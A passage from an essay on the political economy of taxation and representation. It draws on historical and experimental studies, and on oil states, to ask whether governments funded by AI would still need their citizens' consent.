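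Much of the revenue in the following century came from excises on beer, salt and other everyday goods. Excise officers could watch a brewery much more easily than they could count a merchant's silver, and drinkers paid the tax in the price of their beer. Landowners and lenders had something the government could not easily take, and they got a Parliament that listened to them. Millions of other people paid taxes for generations without such representation, and most of the drinkers had no vote until the nineteenth century or later.

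### Strong kings and compelled nobles

Parliament was already more than four hundred years old in 1688, so the events of that year cannot explain its origin. In *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, Deborah Boucoyannis (2015) argues that representation began as a duty and that kings could impose it only where they were already strong. English nobles attended the thirteenth-century Parliament because they held their land from the king. He decided whom to summon, and a noble who stayed away without permission faced a penalty. He also ordered towns and counties to send representatives, at their own expense, with full power to bind the people at home. In much of continental Europe, communities insisted on being consulted before their delegates agreed to anything, but their assemblies ended up weaker.

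Boucoyannis also doubts that medieval taxpayers complied quasi-voluntarily in Levi's sense. Kings spent most of the money on their own wars, often over distant family lands, and offered few public services in return. Even the American slogan "no taxation without representation" fits the bargaining story badly, because Britain and the colonists fought a war instead of trading representation for taxes.

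*Medieval Institutions*, Boucoyannis's summary of a book comparing thirteen European cases, Russia and the Ottoman Empire, gives evidence that English kings were strong before Parliament existed. They were already extracting two to three times as much as French kings. Her records of 317 English nobles suggest that the crown had confiscated land from at least 44 percent of them for breaking their feudal obligations. Taxation was too rare to keep an assembly going, since only 15 percent of meetings in the two decades before the Model Parliament of 1295 had to do with tax. But Parliament was also a high court, and people had lawsuits and petitions every year.

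On this account, strong kings helped create an effective parliament because they taxed the people most able to resist them. English nobles had to pay, so they had a reason to organize and limit what the king could demand. French nobles were largely exempt, so they had much less reason to defend the Estates-General, the French national assembly, which never became a regular part of government.

The evidence is good enough to rule out a simple story in which weak kings sold parliamentary seats for cash, but it has limits. The share of meetings about tax does not measure how important tax was, since one vote on a war tax might matter more than ten sessions of lawsuits. Boucoyannis took her sample of nobles from a biographical dictionary, which may favor nobles who quarreled with the king. Her 2015 article also takes the crown's early strength as given. She accepts that bargaining could win further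 rights once a parliament was established, which is roughly what North and Weingast claim for 1688.

She does find it puzzling, on the bargaining account, that countries with strong parliaments taxed their people more heavily. The illustration above suggests this need not be a puzzle, because if a ruler concedes power to raise revenue, taxpayers who get a parliament should pay more than before.

In England, the crown's need for money strengthened an assembly that already existed and whose members could withhold a great deal. This supports a narrower claim than "states grant rights because they need taxes." If AI let a state do without those taxes, its parliament would lose one source of power, but courts and legal duties had kept the English Parliament meeting when the need for taxes did not.

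### A new tax in Congo

Historical cases cannot separate the effect of taxation from war, trade and everything else that changed at the same time. Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), isolated it with an experiment in Kananga, a Congolese city of about a million people. In 2015 the national government split up Congo's provinces, and Kananga's province lost a diamond-rich territory. The province's revenue fell by 40 percent, according to its finance minister, and the governor turned to the property tax, which almost nobody had ever paid.

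The provincial government randomly chose which of 431 neighborhoods its tax collectors would visit first. From April to December 2016, collectors went door to door in 253 neighborhoods, wrote a taxpayer number on each house, asked for the tax and printed a receipt. Most owners owed about $2, roughly a typical household's daily income. Owners in the other 178 neighborhoods were still supposed to go to the tax ministry to pay. Violence later prevented researchers from surveying part of the city, which left 356 neighborhoods for comparison. Compliance was 11.6 percent in neighborhoods that collectors visited and 0.1 percent in the rest.

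Weigel could not use votes to measure political participation, because Congo had canceled its elections in 2016 and 2017. Instead, the government invited residents to town hall meetings with the finance minister and let them drop anonymous evaluations of its performance into a locked box downtown. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in fares and lost time. In the untaxed neighborhoods, 16 percent attended a meeting or submitted an evaluation. The tax campaign raised that share by 5 percentage points, and the effect showed no sign of fading in the months between the collectors' visits and the meetings.

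About a third of the comments at the meetings explicitly linked paying taxes to better government. One resident complained that the government did nothing about the erosion threatening their neighborhoods and asked, "so why should we pay?" People whose houses had taxpayer numbers were more likely to participate than people the collectors had missed, but those who had paid were no more active than those who had not.

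Weigel considers bargaining the best explanation, partly because 86 percent of the participants in taxed neighborhoods had not paid and could still threaten not to. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 88 percent of all households in those neighborhoods had not paid, so the share among participants is close to what one would expect if payment made no difference. People who had already paid could no longer threaten to withhold that year's tax, yet they participated too. Weigel also finds some support for another explanation, that the campaign convinced residents the government was now capable enough to be worth petitioning. Residents of taxed neighborhoods thought that it had more revenue and wasted less of it.

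The experiment shows that asking people for taxes can lead them to demand something in return, even in a very poor city under an autocratic government. Weigel did not study whether the government then repaired any roads or gave anyone more power. Residents used meetings and a drop box that officials had agreed to provide. In surveys, residents of taxed neighborhoods reported no more engagement in national politics than other residents.

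### Monitoring in Indonesia and anger in Uganda

The political scientist Laura Paler studied whether people watch a government more closely when it spends their taxes than when it spends a windfall, such as income from natural resources. She used public awareness campaigns in Indonesia to vary how citizens saw the source of their government's money. *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?*, the Center for Global Development's announcement of a talk Paler gave on the research, reports that taxpayers were more motivated to monitor and punish their government.

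*Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability* (Martin 2016) summarizes Paler's published article, *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), more cautiously. It reports that taxation made Indonesians more willing to pay for information about the government's performance, but not more politically active overall. Only people who were already active became more likely to act against the incumbent, and only when they had little information. The results seem fairly sound, since a 2022 reanalysis of Paler's data reproduced seven of eight claims, according to the entry *Keeping the Public Purse* in FORRT's replication database.

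A later experiment in Peru found a similar gap between attention and action. Alvarado and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in districts that receive mining fees and varied whether the local budget appeared to come from taxes or from the fees. Feeling more strongly that the tax money was theirs made people more eager to monitor how officials spent it, but did not change what they did immediately afterward.

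Martin tested whether taxation makes people angrier at bad government even when they cannot bargain. Her explanation is loss aversion, people's tendency to mind losing a sum more than they enjoy gaining it. Someone who earns ten dollars and pays five in tax sees poor services as a loss the government has not made up for, while someone who has paid nothing sees even poor services as a small gain.

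In 2012 Martin had 371 residents of Kampala, Uganda's capital, play a game in which a "citizen" could punish a "leader." In one version, the citizen received 1,000 shillings and paid half as a tax, which the experimenters doubled and gave to the leader. In the other, the citizen received 500 shillings and the leader received a grant of 1,000. Either way, the citizen had 500 and the leader had 1,000. The leader then decided how much to share, and the citizen could pay 100 shillings to make the leader lose 400, gaining only satisfaction.

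On average, citizens in the grant version punished leaders who shared less than 408 shillings. Taxed citizens demanded about 460, or 13 percent more. Among wage-earning men over 19, who knew most about taxes, the threshold rose from 362 to 470, but it hardly changed among teenagers. To check whether people simply held leaders to a higher standard with tax money, Martin had 649 people watch the game as outsiders who could pay to punish the leader. They punished equally in both versions, so the anger seems to depend on having lost one's own money.

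Martin also asked people in nine districts which of two imaginary corrupt officials they would rather see punished. They chose officials who had stolen taxes 62 percent of the time and officials who had stolen foreign aid 42 percent of the time. These cases were invented, and the stakes in the game were about 40 American cents, but Ugandan politics offers similar examples. In 2012 nearly $20 million in aid disappeared from accounts in the prime minister's office, and news reports recorded no protests about it. That same year, market traders in the town of Lira, who paid fees to the city, dumped rubbish in front of City Hall because the city had stopped collecting it, and collection soon resumed. Taxation may not fully explain the difference, since the smell was also driving away the traders' customers.

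The leaders in Martin's game did not behave significantly differently when the money came from a tax. They were ordinary residents playing the role, and she warns against reading much into their choices. Still, the result points to a gap in the experimental evidence as a whole. Weigel measured participation, Paler mainly monitoring, and Martin willingness to punish, but a democracy also needs a government that makes concessions and continues to make them after the crisis that made it need the money has passed.

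### Getting the money without the bargain

A government facing angry taxpayers can abolish the tax. Uganda used to collect a graduated tax from all adult men and jail those who did not pay. The opposition campaigned against it, and the government abolished it in 2006. *Understanding Taxation in Uganda* (Martin 2023) finds that the expansion of democracy led to the end of several important taxes. Here democracy changed taxation, the reverse of the bargaining story, in which taxation leads to democracy. Countries that tax more may also be more democratic for other reasons, so comparing countries cannot settle whether taxation leads to democracy.

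Governments can also make taxes harder to see by collecting them through prices, as with the beer taxes that helped pay for Britain's wars. Weigel suggests that some autocrats rely on such taxes and avoid property and income taxes because asking for money draws people into politics. In *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?*, de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues found that countries relying on indirect taxes have less accountable governments than countries relying on direct ones. In a 2020 draft, de la Cuesta and colleagues report that players in Ugandan experiments were less willing to punish leaders when the tax was hidden.

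Better information offers a third way out. In the illustration, the ruler doubled his peak revenue because e fell from 2 to 1. He could get the same 25 without giving up any power if he halved evasion by finding out what people owned. In another experiment in Kananga, the government sent city chiefs to collect the property tax in some neighborhoods and its own agents in others. Balan, Bergeron and colleagues found in *Local Elites as State Capacity* that the chiefs raised compliance by 3.2 percentage points and revenue by 43 percent because they knew more about the residents, but that they also took more bribes.

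AI could give a tax office the chiefs' kind of knowledge about every household at once. It could match invoices with bank records, spot new buildings in satellite images and question each suspicious return without hiring a clerk for each street. Stasavage's later book, *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020), suggests that this could reduce a ruler's need for consent. He argues that early assemblies were more common where rulers had trouble finding out what people produced, and that rulers with capable officials, as in imperial China, could tax without asking for it.

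But he also thinks the order matters, because a society with established assemblies can later build a strong bureaucracy and keep its assemblies. Denmark is an example. A 2011 study of Danish tax audits by the economist Henrik Kleven and his colleagues found almost no evasion of income that employers and banks report directly to the tax office. Danes can hardly hide their wages, and they still vote out governments they dislike. Automated assessment would remove one reason to consult taxpayers, which is more dangerous where they have never had a vote than where they already control the legislature.

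Replacing workers with AI would change the tax base. Income taxes and social insurance contributions, which come mostly from wages, supply roughly half of tax revenue in rich countries. If that income went to the owners of AI systems instead, governments would have far fewer taxpayers to please. Bates and Lien's model implies that the influence those owners gained would depend on how easily they could leave. A government can tax a data center because the building can't be moved across a border, but a company can copy its software to another country in hours and report its profits there.

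## Rulers whose revenue does not come from their people

People can bargain with a ruler over taxes only if the ruler wants their money enough to make concessions for it. A ruler who owns silver mines or oil wells may not want it that much. Political scientists call a state a rentier state if most of its income comes from something other than its people's work, such as oil. They have argued for decades about whether this income keeps dictators in power. No government gets most of its income from AI yet, so rentier states are the best available evidence about how such a government might behave.

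### The revenue example with outside income

The ruler in the earlier example could raise at most 12.5 in taxes without a concession and 25 with one. Suppose he also has an outside income of Z, and that he values money logarithmically. Each doubling of his revenue then pleases him equally, so an extra coin matters less to him the richer he is. The concession is worth

ln((25 + Z) / (12.5 + Z)).

Suppose it costs him 0.1 on the same scale, because an assembly will sometimes stop him from doing what he wants.

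| Outside income Z | Outside share of revenue before the concession | Value of the concession | The ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.69 | Concedes |
| 25 | 67% | 0.29 | Concedes |
| 100 | 89% | 0.11 | Just concedes |
| 500 | 98% | 0.02 | Refuses |

He stops conceding when Z passes about 106. If the concession cost him 0.3 instead, he would stop at about 23. Outside income therefore ends the most costly concessions first, so a ruler with an oil field might keep consulting merchants about harbor fees long after closing an elected parliament.

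This result depends on the ruler valuing extra money less as he gets richer. If he always values it the same, the concession is worth 12.5 to him whether he has nothing else or 500 in the treasury, so if he would concede when he has nothing, the 500 doesn't change his decision. Kings at war came close to this, since the enemy could always spend more. The example also leaves out that outside income can pay for police, and for jobs and contracts that win over people who would otherwise have led the opposition.

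### American silver and the Castilian Cortes

Philip II of Spain never had enough money, but American silver still helped him avoid a constitutional bargain. Early in the sixteenth century, new taxes in Castile needed the consent of the Cortes, an assembly in which eighteen cities held the votes. Drelichman and Voth (2008), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse in Early Modern Spain*, argue that Castile could well have followed England toward a constitutional settlement, and that the silver helped prevent it.

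The Crown took a fifth of what private miners produced in the Americas, and the Cortes had no say over that money. This silver was never the main source of royal revenue, and at its peak, in 1587–89, it supplied 29 percent. Oil and gas supplied 24 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue in the early 2000s and 82 percent of Saudi Arabia's. In the example above, a ruler with an outside share of 29 percent would still value the concession at more than 0.5 and would readily grant it.

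Silver mattered more than its share suggests because Philip could borrow against it. Genoese bankers gave him short-term loans, sometimes at more than 20 percent interest, because they knew a treasure fleet would regularly bring him cash. They took long-term bonds as security, and existing Castilian taxes paid the interest on those bonds. None of this required the consent of the Cortes. Philip spent the loans on his wars, and when the debt outgrew his income he stopped paying the bankers and asked the Cortes for higher taxes. By then the cities could hardly refuse, because the army was already in the field and the default also hurt creditors in the cities. Those creditors, many of them prominent, probably preferred a higher tax to a longer default.

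Philip did this in 1575, when he suspended payments and asked the Cortes to triple the sales tax. While the two sides argued, Spanish regiments that had gone more than a year without pay sacked Antwerp, a loyal city, and the revolt in the Low Countries spread. The Cortes then doubled the tax, but won few concessions and no new control over spending. By 1598 Philip's long-term debt was seven times his annual revenue. Henry VIII of England, who had no silver, never managed to borrow more than twice his annual revenue.

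After losing the Armada in 1588, Philip needed the Cortes again, and this time it attached conditions to the new taxes and set up a commission to enforce them. Philip and his successors diverted the money anyway. From the 1620s the king filled the commission with his own men, and after 1663 the Cortes met only for ceremonies. Silver revenue was dwindling by then, so the Crown depended on Castilian taxpayers more than before. The cities gained little from this dependence because they no longer had an assembly that could make a king keep his word. The taxpayers were also getting poorer. Charotti and co-authors estimate that Spain's output per person was almost 40 percent higher in 1600 than it would have been without American treasure, and 40 percent lower in 1750.

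Silver was not the only cause of the Cortes' decline. Ferdinand and Isabella had already brought the nobles, the Church and the courts under royal control, and Charles V defeated a revolt of the Castilian cities in 1521, more than twenty years before the great silver mine at Potosí opened. Drelichman and Voth concede that nobody can know what would have happened without the mines. Still, Philip's use of his silver suggests that a legislature could lose influence even if AI supplied only part of the government's revenue. That income would only need to be large and steady enough for the government to borrow against it and spend the money before asking anyone.

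### Oil and dictatorship

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that exported a lot of oil were more authoritarian, and not just in the Middle East. He considered three possible explanations: oil governments can keep taxes low and hand out favors, they can pay for repression, and a country that grows rich on oil may not develop the educated, specialized workforce that tends to demand a say in government.

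Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, found no sign that oil or minerals made countries less democratic. They compared countries with their own past, using records that go back to 1800, because comparisons between countries can mislead. Saudi Arabia, for example, differs from Denmark in much besides oil. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, only eight tended to become less democratic as their resource income rose. In 19, democracy and resource income rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

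Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and raised two objections. One is that Haber and Menaldo looked at whether oil countries became more democratic over time, when they should have asked whether those countries kept up with countries without oil. Oil countries became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratized much more.

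The other objection is that for most of those two centuries governments got little money from oil. In 1918 Mexico became the first country to produce $100 worth of oil per person. Until the 1970s a handful of Western companies, nicknamed the Seven Sisters, kept most of the profit from wells in poorer countries. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

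The political effect of oil seems to have come after the revenue. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate, about 1.7 percent a year. Between 1981 and 2002, the rate was 3.70 percent without oil and 1.56 percent with it. At those rates, about 56 percent of dictatorships without oil would have become democracies over the 22 years, compared with 29 percent of those with oil. Among the largest producers, the yearly rate was 0.74 percent.

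Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove nationalization caused the change, because they lack good data on it. Their estimates of the size of the change also vary. In one model, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years if the effect begins after 1980, and by 4.7 points if it begins after 1984. But their account explains why Ross found an effect and Haber and Menaldo did not. Ross's review of the field, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), concludes that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

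Most of these studies measured the value of the oil in a country's territory, which differs from the government's income from it. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014), in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, tested the theory more directly with a new dataset of government revenue. They estimate that a typical dictatorship whose non-tax revenue equals 2 percent of GDP has a 4.2 percent chance of becoming a democracy in a given year. The chance falls to 1.6 percent when non-tax revenue is 10 percent of GDP, and to 0.44 percent when it is 20 percent, roughly the level of Gabon or Chad in 2008. The 0.44 percent estimate is imprecise.

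Prichard and colleagues' results for taxation are much weaker. If people win rights by bargaining over taxes, dictatorships that collect more tax should become democracies more often, but they found no consistent sign of this. In some of their models, higher taxes went with a lower chance of becoming a democracy. They suggest that heavy taxation may be a sign of a capable state, which can resist its opponents as well as tax them. But the result also fits a different account of the oil states, in which oil money protects dictators mainly by paying for favors and police, and the missing tax bargain matters less. The published version of the study, *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (2018), describes the effect of non-tax revenue as long-term and mostly due to oil, because governments are better at raising revenue from oil than from other minerals.

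Latin America is an exception. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, countries there with a lot of oil have been more democratic on average than their neighbors, and dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratize. The political scientist Thad Dunning explains this by inequality. Where a few families own most of the wealth, they fear that voters will take it. Oil revenue eases this fear because the government can pay for schools and pensions without taxing their land. AI revenue might also reassure rich people whose money is in something else, but it would not reassure the owners of AI companies, who would be the ones paying.

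In 2005 the political scientist Michael Herb questioned comparing oil states with other countries of similar income. Rich countries tend to be democracies, so oil states look unusually undemocratic for their wealth. But many of them would be poor without oil, and poor countries are less often democratic anyway. When Herb left resource wealth out of national income, the link between oil and dictatorship disappeared. On this view, oil may have made the Gulf monarchies rich without changing the kind of government they would have had.

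### The Gulf monarchies

Before oil, Kuwait's rulers had to bargain because they lived largely on taxes from pearl fishing and trade. In 1910, several leading pearl merchants sailed to Bahrain in protest at new demands, and the ruler had to coax them back. After Kuwait began exporting oil in 1946, the ruler no longer needed the merchants' money, and they came to depend on his contracts.

Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are the closest existing examples of states that can do without most of their citizens' taxes and private-sector work. They also need few citizens to fight, since they rely on foreign allies and recruit some foreigners, although all three have conscription. Their citizens live well. Kuwaitis pay no income tax and get free schooling and medical care, cheap fuel and electricity, and help with housing, and most employed Kuwaitis work for the government. In January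 2011, days after protesters drove out Tunisia's president, Kuwait's emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,600) and free basic food for more than a year, officially to mark national anniversaries. Over the next two months, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion in new spending.

Rulers with oil do not always share the revenue with their people. The essay *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil and draws on a study by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Eibl and Hertog contrast Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s and later earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the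 money. In *Position* (2026), a proposal for a tax on AI use, Irwin, Wu and Barez write that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Oman's citizens, and it overlooks the main question, why a sultan who did not need his people's taxes spent so much on them.

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a serious threat of revolt spend broadly to prevent one. Oman's sultan, for example, came to power in 1970 in the middle of a left-wing rebellion. Citizens of the Gulf states have therefore kept some leverage because of the trouble they could cause. A ruler who became confident that he could detect and suppress a revolt would lose this reason to be generous.

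Gulf rulers have also granted money much more readily than rights. In March 2011 more than 130 Emiratis petitioned for a fully elected legislature with real powers. The authorities arrested some signatories, and in 2013 a court convicted 69 people of plotting against the government. The UAE's Federal National Council can only advise. The rulers appoint half of its forty members, and voters chosen by the rulers elect the other half. Qatar held its first election for a legislative council in 2021 and abolished such elections in 2024. Saudi Arabia introduced a value-added tax in 2018 and tripled it to 15 percent in 2020, but it still has no elected national legislature. So a ruler can start taxing people again without giving them more say in government.

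Kuwait was long the exception. Its National Assembly, which dates from the early 1960s, had fifty elected members who could question ministers and force them out. Kuwait and the UAE both have enormous oil wealth and few citizens, so oil cannot explain the difference. In *The Wages of Oil* (2014), Herb traces the difference largely to Iraq, which claimed Kuwait when it became independent in 1961 and invaded in 1990. Both times, the ruling family needed to show the world that Kuwaitis supported it, and oil could not replace that support. In October 1990, in exile in Saudi Arabia, the family promised opposition leaders that it would restore the constitution, and Kuwait held elections in 1992.

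Herb also found that Kuwait's parliament had made the country's economy less dynamic than Dubai's. Kuwaiti voters mostly live on state salaries, and private companies pay little tax and employ few citizens, so voters gain almost nothing when business grows. They used parliament to demand higher pay and to obstruct private projects. The UAE's ruling families, who own much of what gets built and answer to no voters, developed ports, airlines and hotels with foreign labor. Voters in an automated economy might behave like the Kuwaitis if they lived on state payments and had no stake in the companies.

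The Kuwaiti exception ended in May 2024, when the emir dissolved the assembly and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, many of them women who had acquired it by marrying Kuwaitis. No foreign army was threatening the country at the time, and the emir did not need the assembly's consent for his revenue. After sixty years of elections, Kuwaitis were used to taking part in politics, but they had no means of stopping him.

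Most of the workers these economies do need are foreigners. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of the UAE and about two in three in Kuwait. Under the kafala sponsorship system, a migrant's right to stay has traditionally depended on one employer, who could often prevent him from changing jobs. Several Gulf states have loosened these rules, but migrants still have almost no path to citizenship. When workers in Doha protested over unpaid wages in August 2022, three months before the World Cup, Qatar detained dozens of them and deported some. Migrants cannot turn the need for their labor into political influence, because the state can send them home and replace them one by one.

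Gulf citizens receive a share of the wealth although the economy hardly needs their work, while the migrants who do the work receive no such share. Legal membership matters more to a person's treatment there than economic usefulness does. This is encouraging for people who might lose their jobs to AI, as long as they keep their citizenship and the government has enough money for each of them. Gulf states can afford their generosity partly because they have so few citizens.

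### Norway and Botswana

When Norway struck oil in 1969, men and women had both been voting for more than half a century. The state taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent and puts its net oil income into a fund that invests abroad. Drago and Laine value the fund at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian. Under a rule that parliament adopted in 2001 and later tightened, governments should on average spend no more from the fund than its expected return, now 3 percent a year. That money covers roughly a fifth of the budget, and Norwegians pay for most of the rest through income tax and a 25 percent value-added tax.

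The usual explanation is that strong institutions came before the oil. The economist Steinar Holden, quoted by Drago and Laine, points out that Norway already had a stable democracy, honest officials, working courts and a critical press when it found oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that countries with fairly strong democracies did not.

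Norway is in one respect an easier case than Botswana, because its government kept taxing its people and so never became a full rentier state. Botswana got 56 percent of its revenue from minerals, mostly diamonds, in the early 2000s, and it has held regular elections since independence in 1966. The same party won them all until 2024, when voters removed it and the president conceded two days after the vote. Botswana was far poorer than Norway when it found its diamonds, so a country does not have to be rich before it finds resources to keep holding elections while relying on them for revenue.

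Prichard and colleagues' results are less reassuring. They found no significant effect of non-tax revenue on whether existing democracies survived, but found one for the share of revenue that comes from taxes. By their estimate, a typical democracy that gets 90 percent of its revenue from taxes has less than a 1 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship in a given year. One that gets only 20 percent has about a 7 percent chance, with a wide margin of error. Norway and Botswana also needed their people as workers and soldiers the whole time.

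### Whether AI income would be like oil

Drago and Laine expect AI to have the political effects of oil. AI takes enormous capital to develop, a few companies and governments are likely to control it, and whoever earns money from it will not need ordinary people's labor. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect a government that no longer depends on its people's productivity to spend less on their schooling. They also expect it to spend less on roads and courts. They think AI would be worse than oil, because oil states still need people to run them, and because oil runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop the rest of the economy.

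AI may never earn this kind of income. Oil is lucrative because some of it costs far less to pump than it sells for. If a barrel costs $10 to produce and sells for $70, a government that takes 90 percent of the profit gets $54. AI developers compete with one another, and American and Chinese companies offer similar products. If competition forces a company to charge $10 for a service that costs it $9, the same tax brings in 90 cents. Most of the benefit then goes to customers.

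AI income also depends on repeated investment. Oil stays in the ground until somebody wants it, but chips lose most of their value within several years and a leading model can fall behind in months. If a government took nearly all the profit, nobody would pay for the next generation of chips and models. Gulf rulers can take that much from their oil fields because the fields cannot leave or go out of date.

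This objection weakens the claim that governments would get rich from AI more than the claim that they would stop needing their people. Constant renewal makes a government dependent on investors, engineers and chip suppliers, but that does little to help other workers, such as bus drivers. Competition among AI companies may also just move the profit to the owners of scarce assets, such as chip factories, power stations or land with a grid connection. Oil states sell mostly to foreigners, while AI companies sell much of their output at home and need customers with money, which might help ordinary people. Drago and Laine reply that companies and governments could trade mainly with each other. That is possible, but it would mean giving up consumer markets that now make up more than half of most rich economies.

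Oil wealth seems to have begun protecting dictators only when their governments took the profits from foreign companies. AI companies today are in roughly the position those oil companies, known as the Seven Sisters, were in before that, because governments have yet to take most of their profits. If AI replaced most workers, governments would have to tax those profits heavily to support everyone else, which would give them the kind of income that made oil dictators secure. Norway also takes most of the profit from its oil and has remained a democracy, so the danger depends largely on who controls the government when the money arrives.

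### What governments tax now and what they could tax instead

Governments in rich countries still get most of their revenue by taxing what people earn and spend. In the OECD, a group made up mainly of rich democracies, personal income taxes and social security contributions supply about half of tax revenue, in roughly equal shares, and most of that money comes from wages. Taxes on consumption bring in nearly a third. Taxes on corporate profits supplied 11.5 percent in 2022, according to Drago and Laine. The United States federal government has no general sales tax and relies on wages even more. In fiscal year 2024 it got about half of its revenue from individual income taxes, 35 percent from payroll taxes and 11 percent from corporate income taxes.

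The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood studied in 2025 what would happen to such a system as AI took over work. Irwin and colleagues give their formula for the most that taxes on labor can raise as a share of GDP:

s / (1 + εs),

where s is the labor share and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes on it rise. If ε is 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, the ceiling is 46 percent of GDP when the labor share is 60 percent. It falls to 26 percent when the labor share is 30 percent, and to under 10 percent when it is 10 percent. OECD countries now collect about a third of GDP in taxes of all kinds. They could therefore lose a good part of their labor income and still pay their bills from wages in theory, though only at tax rates that no electorate has accepted.

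Korinek and Lockwood distinguish two stages. In the first, people earn a much smaller share of national income but still consume most of what the economy produces, so governments should rely more on taxing consumption. In the second, AI systems consume much of what the economy produces, for example to build more AI, and the government must decide how much of this AI capital to take each year.

A consumption tax would keep raising revenue during the first stage, but it might not preserve people's leverage. Suppose the state pays someone $1,000 a month and gets $200 of it back in sales tax. If she stopped spending in protest, the state would lose $200 of its own money and could save $1,000 by stopping her payment. The tax gives her leverage only if she has an income that does not come from the state.

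Irwin and colleagues want researchers to study a token tax, a consumption tax on AI. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and AI companies commonly charge by the number of tokens used. Under a 10 percent tax, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The country where the customer lives would collect the money, so countries without their own AI companies would get some of it. Since companies can misreport how many tokens they used, the cloud providers that run the models would check the counts. If an outside check failed, they would charge a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the model itself.

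The tax would fall only on final customers. A student who pays for a chatbot would pay it, but an insurance company that replaced its claims staff with AI would not, because it uses AI to produce something else. Economists have good reasons for this exemption, since a tax on every step of production builds up and distorts what companies buy. But the exemption means the tax would miss most of the AI that replaces workers. It would therefore do little to close the gap Irwin and colleagues complain about between heavily taxed wages and lightly taxed machines. People could also avoid the tax by running a model on their own computers, a problem the paper leaves for further research. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the countries with the leading AI companies might block the tax, and they urge lawmakers to pass such laws while governments still have reasons to care about citizens.

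### Bargaining with the owners of AI

If AI companies paid most of the taxes, governments would still have to bargain, but with those companies. Ireland is already in a similar position on a smaller scale. About a quarter of its tax revenue comes from corporate profits, and ten companies, mostly American technology and drug firms, pay more than half of that. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. The Irish government challenged the order in court alongside Apple because it did not want to frighten off other companies, but it lost in 2024.

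The source of a government's revenue is a poor guide to how it treats people. Ireland gets an unusually large share of its revenue from a few companies, and its voters have kept their democracy and gained jobs and public money. Drago and Laine say that people will know the intelligence curse is taking hold when government revenue looks more like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's than like the OECD average, but Norway is among the best-governed countries in the world. Still, Apple had an influence over Irish tax policy that no Irish nurse has, as Bates and Lien's model of mobile taxpayers predicts.

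The owners of AI companies would use such influence for themselves, seeking secure property, predictable courts and low taxes, much as the landowners and lenders in England's Parliament did after 1688. Some of that could protect everyone, because a court that can stop a government from seizing a data center may also stop it from seizing a house. But most English people waited well over a century after 1688 for the vote, even though they had work and taxes to withhold. People with neither to withhold would have to hope that the owners quarreled among themselves and sought allies.

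A government could also end the bargaining by taking over the companies, as the oil states did in the 1970s. It would then need the engineers but not the shareholders, and its revenue would no longer depend on any taxpayer's consent. The result would be close to the Saudi arrangement under a dictator, but might look more like Norway's under an elected parliament. Governments could instead give citizens direct ownership of AI, so that the taxpayers and the public were the same people. An elected government would have to do this while voters still had the power to force it to.

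## Mass armies and political rights

Soldiers, like taxpayers, can make themselves hard to compel. They can desert, surrender early or refuse orders to advance. A ruler who needs many people to fight willingly therefore has a reason to offer them something. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men as young as 19 if they had served in the war. The United States paid for its veterans' education after the Second World War. In 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-old men to fight in Vietnam, it lowered the voting age from 21 to 18.

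In *Rewarding Sacrifice*, Levy (2012) uses "convertibility" to mean the ability of groups to turn military service into rights and standing in civilian life. He asks why the "exchange rate" varies, and suggests that soldiers get more when a large share of the population serves, when people feel threatened from abroad, and when they see citizenship as earned through duty. He leaves these hypotheses for others to test. He expects the exchange mainly in democracies. In many autocracies, he writes, service brings direct advantages to those who serve but creates no wider social contract.

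The size of the army matters because a ruler can pay a small one. Suppose a country has 40 million people and a national income of $400 billion. Hiring 40,000 soldiers at $20,000 each costs 0.2 percent of that income. Hiring 4 million costs 20 percent, not counting equipment, and the government would have to raise the pay to attract people who did not want to go. Conscription avoids this bill by taking the labor as a tax. But conscripts who think conscription is unfair will hide or run away. Like Levi's taxpayers, they comply more readily when they believe that everyone else has to.

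### Andreski's ratio

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski turned this idea into a prediction in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). His military participation ratio is the share of a state's population used for military purposes. He expected less inequality where the ratio is high, because rulers need the masses, who have weapons and training. Where a few specialists do the fighting, he expected them, or whoever commands them, to take most of the wealth and privileges.

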